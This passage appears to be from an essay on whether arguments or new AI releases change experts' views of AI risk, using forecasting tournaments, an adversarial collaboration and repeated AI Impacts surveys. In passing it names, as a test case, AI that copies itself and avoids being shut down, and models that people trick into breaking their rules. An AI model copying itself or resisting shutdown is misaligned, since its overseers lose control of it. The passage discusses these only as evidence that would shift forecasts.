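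Some evidence could separate the three. A 2016 email or research plan estimating how much of the alignment problem lay in specification would directly establish the earlier position. If a similar estimate from 2021 were much lower, and its author mentioned GPT-3, that would show an update already made. If both estimates were equally low, GPT-4 had little to change. Notes from the people at OpenAI or Anthropic who spoke to Soares could confirm his prediction, though not his view in 2016. Comments left under the essay on wishes before 2020 would show how readers understood it before anyone had a stake in the answer. One reviewer says that apparently literate readers interpreted it as Barnett does even then.

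It is harder to tell whether someone is ignoring the evidence, because a person who ignores it and a person whose theory it doesn't affect would both keep the same position. We can distinguish them by whether they name in advance a result that would shift their view, and then shift it when that result occurs. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's view that the problem was never about prediction, wrote in Barnett's thread that he would be moved by language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on inputs or outputs. Barnett asked Soares what the models of the next few years would still be unable to do. Soares doubted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would, if asked what a superintelligence should do, come up with an indirect answer like coherent extrapolated volition. He added that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially,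 but that a model coming up with the argument unaided would be at least some evidence. Barnett and MIRI could still disagree about how strong that evidence would be.

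## Do arguments move experts when no new development intervenes?

An observer cannot rerun 2023 without GPT-4, or without Barnett, to see what MIRI would have said. Studying groups partly solves this problem. Researchers can present the same arguments to many people over a few weeks, while little changes in AI, and count how many change their views. They can also ask many people the same question before and after a major release and compare the answers.

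The first design works best with a comparison group. Suppose forecasters who debate for two months lower their estimate of some risk by 5 points on average, while similar forecasters who only follow the news lower theirs by 4 points. The debate then accounts for 1 point. Without the second group, an observer would credit the debate with all 5.

### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages in four months. The organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate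 forecasts and written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

The timing suits the first design because participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and GPT-3 was already two years old. But in July, during the same period, results on two tests led Lifland to bring his median forecast for AGI forward by ten years.

AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI risk after four months in which they were rewarded for persuading each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

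Some readers blamed the tournament. One participant said that team discussion had tailed off, and another had noticed nobody with much machine learning expertise. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three tests. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.3%. The superforecasters had kept the less accurate view through months of contact with people who expected faster progress. That doesn't make them wrong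 about extinction, but it suggests that failing to be persuaded isn't always a sign of good judgement.

### Eight weeks of argument after GPT-4

To answer the complaints, the institute then ran a smaller and more intensive project from 1 April to 31 May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to find out what evidence would change their minds.

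Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The team found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

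The project paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this century could be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

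| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups' median forecasts shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but the concerned median was still about 167 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times. Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

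The debate does not account for all of that. GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the project began, and politicians and the public had started to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues quote three such explanations, with falls from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. If each comes from a different person, those falls make up 38 of the roughly 51 points by which the whole group's forecasts fell. Around three-quarters of the fall would then have come from people who credited events outside the project, though one of them said the events were only part of the reason.

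Those events are hard to classify. A government's interest in regulation is neither an argument addressed to the forecaster nor a development in AI, although GPT-4 helped prompt it and public arguments may have too. The participant who had started at 60% mentioned a public statement by most of the field's leading figures.

Of the other three, one had come to better understand how often other species died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The first change sounds like the effect of an argument, and the second may be. So two of the eleven, or perhaps three, lowered their forecasts because of something they may have learned in the debate.

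Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so few moved. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had made. The two sides also agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. A sceptic could therefore accept much of the argument and still give a tiny probability for 2100.

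The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected real demonstrations of dangerous abilities to move them. Participants were asked to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of how far a useful crux might move one person, a sceptic with a 1% forecast thinks an unnamed event is 20% likely. That forecast would rise to about 3.4% if the event happened and fall to about 0.4% if it didn't.

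All 22 people took part in the debate, so there is no comparison group to show how far similar people would have moved that spring without it. This probably makes the debate look more influential than it was, since reactions to GPT-4 account for much of the movement. In both the project and the tournament, people with settled and opposed views argued about a remote catastrophe for a few months, and their estimates moved little.

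### The same questions before and after ChatGPT

Surveys repeated over several years use the second design. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when they expect *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers, then average the curves to find the year by which the group gives a 50% chance of reaching it.

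The forecast year moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, although GPT-3 and most of the argument over sudden jumps came in between. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found little change. Newly contacted researchers gave 2060, compared with 2058, by the paper's calculation, for those surveyed in 2016.

The date then jumped, as the table of the three latest surveys shows. The figures for the first two surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and those for the third come from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the third survey in September 2026, 21 months after it collected the answers.

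| Survey | 50% date, machines better at every task | 50% date, every occupation automatable | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar: median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

The surveys were about fourteen months apart. In the first interval, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. In the second, it moved 5 years earlier. The date had changed by only one year over the six years before these intervals. This contrast is good evidence that something in late 2022 and 2023 changed AI researchers' views, and the releases are the obvious candidate.

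In the year when expected dates moved most, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power stayed at 5%, and the mean hardly changed. On a question about humans failing to control advanced AI, the median stayed at 10% and the mean fell slightly. Researchers seem to have come to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

The median doubled by December 2024, but this overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

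The other oddity is that the releases changed researchers' short-range forecasts less than their long-range ones. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would manage each of 32 specific tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. The wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by about a third. A proportional change would have brought a task expected in six years two years closer. The difference is surprising if researchers were simply basing their forecasts on measured progress. They may have reinterpreted what progress on tasks implies, or the most distant forecasts may just be the least firm.

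### What a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude

The people who answered in 2023 may have differed from those who answered in 2022. AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues held opinions very similar to everyone else's. This check addresses the wider invitation, but the people publishing at those two venues may also have changed between the surveys. When a field doubles its intake during a boom, many of the new members will have joined because they expected great things of AI, so newcomers may account for some of the change in opinion.

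The third survey has a similar weakness. About 10% of those invited answered, down from 15% in 2023. According to Portfolio, its organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. If those researchers expect AI sooner than university researchers do, the real change since 2023 may be larger than five years.

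To limit bias in who responds, AI Impacts leaves any mention of risk out of its survey invitations and pays participants. Grace's blog post *FAQ* reports that the median chance of extinction was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts for the topic did not produce that figure. People who had barely met the arguments therefore gave the same median as the whole sample, although respondents who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher numbers. Reading about the risks may have made them worried, or worried people may read more about them.

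Public argument about AI also increased in the same months. Two widely signed letters warned about AI in 2023, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulating it. Grace and colleagues list these events alongside ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors when they describe the year before the survey. The survey had no question about people's reasons for their forecasts, so it can't show how much of the 13-year shift came from the releases and how much from the debate. The answers hint that the releases mattered more, because the letters were mostly about danger, and estimates of danger stayed where they were while the expected dates moved.

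Question wording has very large effects on forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the change in forecasts over the most eventful year on record. Asking about occupations instead of tasks delayed the date by another seven decades. Grace and colleagues also mention that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded.

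Because AI Impacts has kept its wordings almost identical, these effects distort the level of each forecast much more than the change between forecasts. Both wordings also gave earlier dates in 2023 than the combined figure for 2022. Comparing surveys from different organisations can mislead. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. That is later than AI Impacts' figure of 2042 from December 2024, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show that experts had become more cautious.

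### Asking the same people twice

A panel avoids the problem of changed samples by surveying the same people again. The 2019 survey did this on a small scale with some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, while the new sample's date was close to the original sample's. The panel was so small that chance could explain the change. Still, it shows that individuals can change their forecasts while the average stays steady.

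The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger. The institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. In the first round, in summer 2025, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It asked again in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

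The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Nine months of rapid progress therefore produced a small average rise, with larger individual changes in both directions.

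The gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without anyone arranging a debate. Similar kinds of people had argued for months in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, and converged much less. This is only weak evidence that developments change positions more than arguments do. Predicting AI's importance is a different task from predicting extinction, and people agree more easily about something that is visibly happening. The institute also publishes its results, so panelists can read what the others think and move towards their views.

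For most of its questions, the panel has not yet run long enough to show how experts react to a particular result. Forecasters in the 2026 round also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the median expert expected for the year had arrived within about three weeks. An observer would need answers to the same question from a later round to see whether panelists changed their longer-term forecasts or decided that they had misjudged one test.

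The AGI date of 2050 has no earlier value to compare it with. It is also an indirect forecast, because the institute asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. In an earlier question of this type, the panel predicted which of three scenarios other panelists would choose as closest to reality in 2030, and the institute reported the answers as though they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* and in a longer post, and the institute quickly changed the wording of its report in response. Anyone could check this criticism against the question itself.

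### People who had already heard the arguments

Bengio's change of view resembles the second design applied to one person. Russell's book had not changed Bengio's fundamental beliefs, and he became one of the best-known scientists warning about the risk only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. So the book and the releases seem to have caused the change together.

The surveys help to test that reading because they give an idea of how the releases affected researchers in general. The typical respondent in 2023 had been through the same surprise as Bengio and had moved the date of powerful AI by many years, but gave the same chance of disaster as respondents had a year before. The surprise alone evidently didn't make people worried. Unlike most of them, Bengio had already studied an argument for why such machines might be dangerous. Only about one respondent in ten reported a particular interest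 in the social effects of machines smarter than people.

But other differences could explain it too. Bengio had spent decades building these methods, and feelings of responsibility might matter more to him than to a graduate student with one conference paper. LeCun also knew the arguments and saw the same releases, but he has not adopted Bengio's view. So the combination isn't sufficient to change an expert's position, though it may have contributed in Bengio's case. Bengio's own account may also overstate ChatGPT's role.

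The "Diary of a Doomer" posts of 2026 give argument less credit than Bengio's story does. They attribute the machine learning field's later interest in alignment to the practical usefulness of alignment methods. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, so the posts concede that years of argument from that side did less than its tools. The concession is more believable because people seldom say this about their own efforts.

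One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano was among the researchers who developed it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. A company that wants an assistant to follow instructions needs a method like this, whether or not its staff worry about human extinction.

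If this explanation is right, the growth of alignment research after 2022 is poor evidence that critics of the field's earlier indifference had persuaded researchers. A researcher can work on making chatbots behave better and still put the risk of catastrophe at zero. The 2023 survey fits the explanation fairly well. About 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. More than half called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents in general did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

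Argument may still have mattered at an earlier stage. Christiano worked on human feedback partly because he was persuaded that future systems might pursue the wrong goals. If he and others had not been persuaded, someone else might have invented the method later for commercial reasons, or companies might have settled on a different one. If argument did matter in this way, it persuaded a few people who built something useful, and its usefulness attracted everyone else. An observer who surveyed the newcomers would then find hardly anyone whom the argument had persuaded.

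### From groups to single cases

An observer can use group results to set a starting probability before looking at the details of a case. The adversarial collaboration is the closest match because it records individuals who changed their forecasts and the reasons most of them gave. The observer already knows that the person in question changed their view, so the right comparison is with the six concerned participants who changed theirs, not all eleven. An argument may have moved one or two of those six, or three counting the participant who gave no reason.

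Suppose the observer takes the middle figure and starts with two chances in six that a critic's argument played a part. The person's new text then follows the critic's reasoning step by step. Under the assumption in the worked example about dates, this is six times as likely if the critic played a part, so the odds rise from 1:2 to 3:1, or 75%. Starting from one chance in six would give 55%, and from three in six 86%. Good evidence about the case therefore matters more than the exact starting point, though a starting point based on six people deserves little confidence.

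One in three is probably too low a starting point for some kinds of criticism. The participants were arguing about a forecast for 2100 that nobody can check, and the researchers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. Peter Johnson and titotal pointed out errors in a published model, which its authors could confirm by running the code and then corrected. The institute changed its report about the three scenarios for the same reason. When a critic finds this sort of mistake, an observer should start well above one in three. That figure seems closer for a dispute like the one between Barnett and MIRI, over what old essays meant and how much a good specification is worth.

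A community answering its critics also works differently from a group of paid forecasters. It has years instead of eight weeks, so an argument that fails at first may succeed after being repeated. Its members have reputations and past statements to protect, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues withheld participants' names from the report, so a participant risked little by changing their mind. That should have made persuasion easier in the collaboration, which makes the small effects there stronger evidence that arguments alone move experts little. But the forecasters had no shared research to revise. A community can accept a criticism by dropping a premise, changing what it studies or running a new test, and a single percentage would not show any of these changes.

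Arguments can also change a community's views by attracting new members. Students join AI safety every year because its arguments impress them, but nobody joined the adversarial collaboration partway through for that reason. The sceptics in the project were mostly experienced forecasters with settled habits of judgement, who started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If arguments mainly persuade people who have not yet formed a view, an experiment on 22 people chosen for their firm opinions would miss most of the effect.
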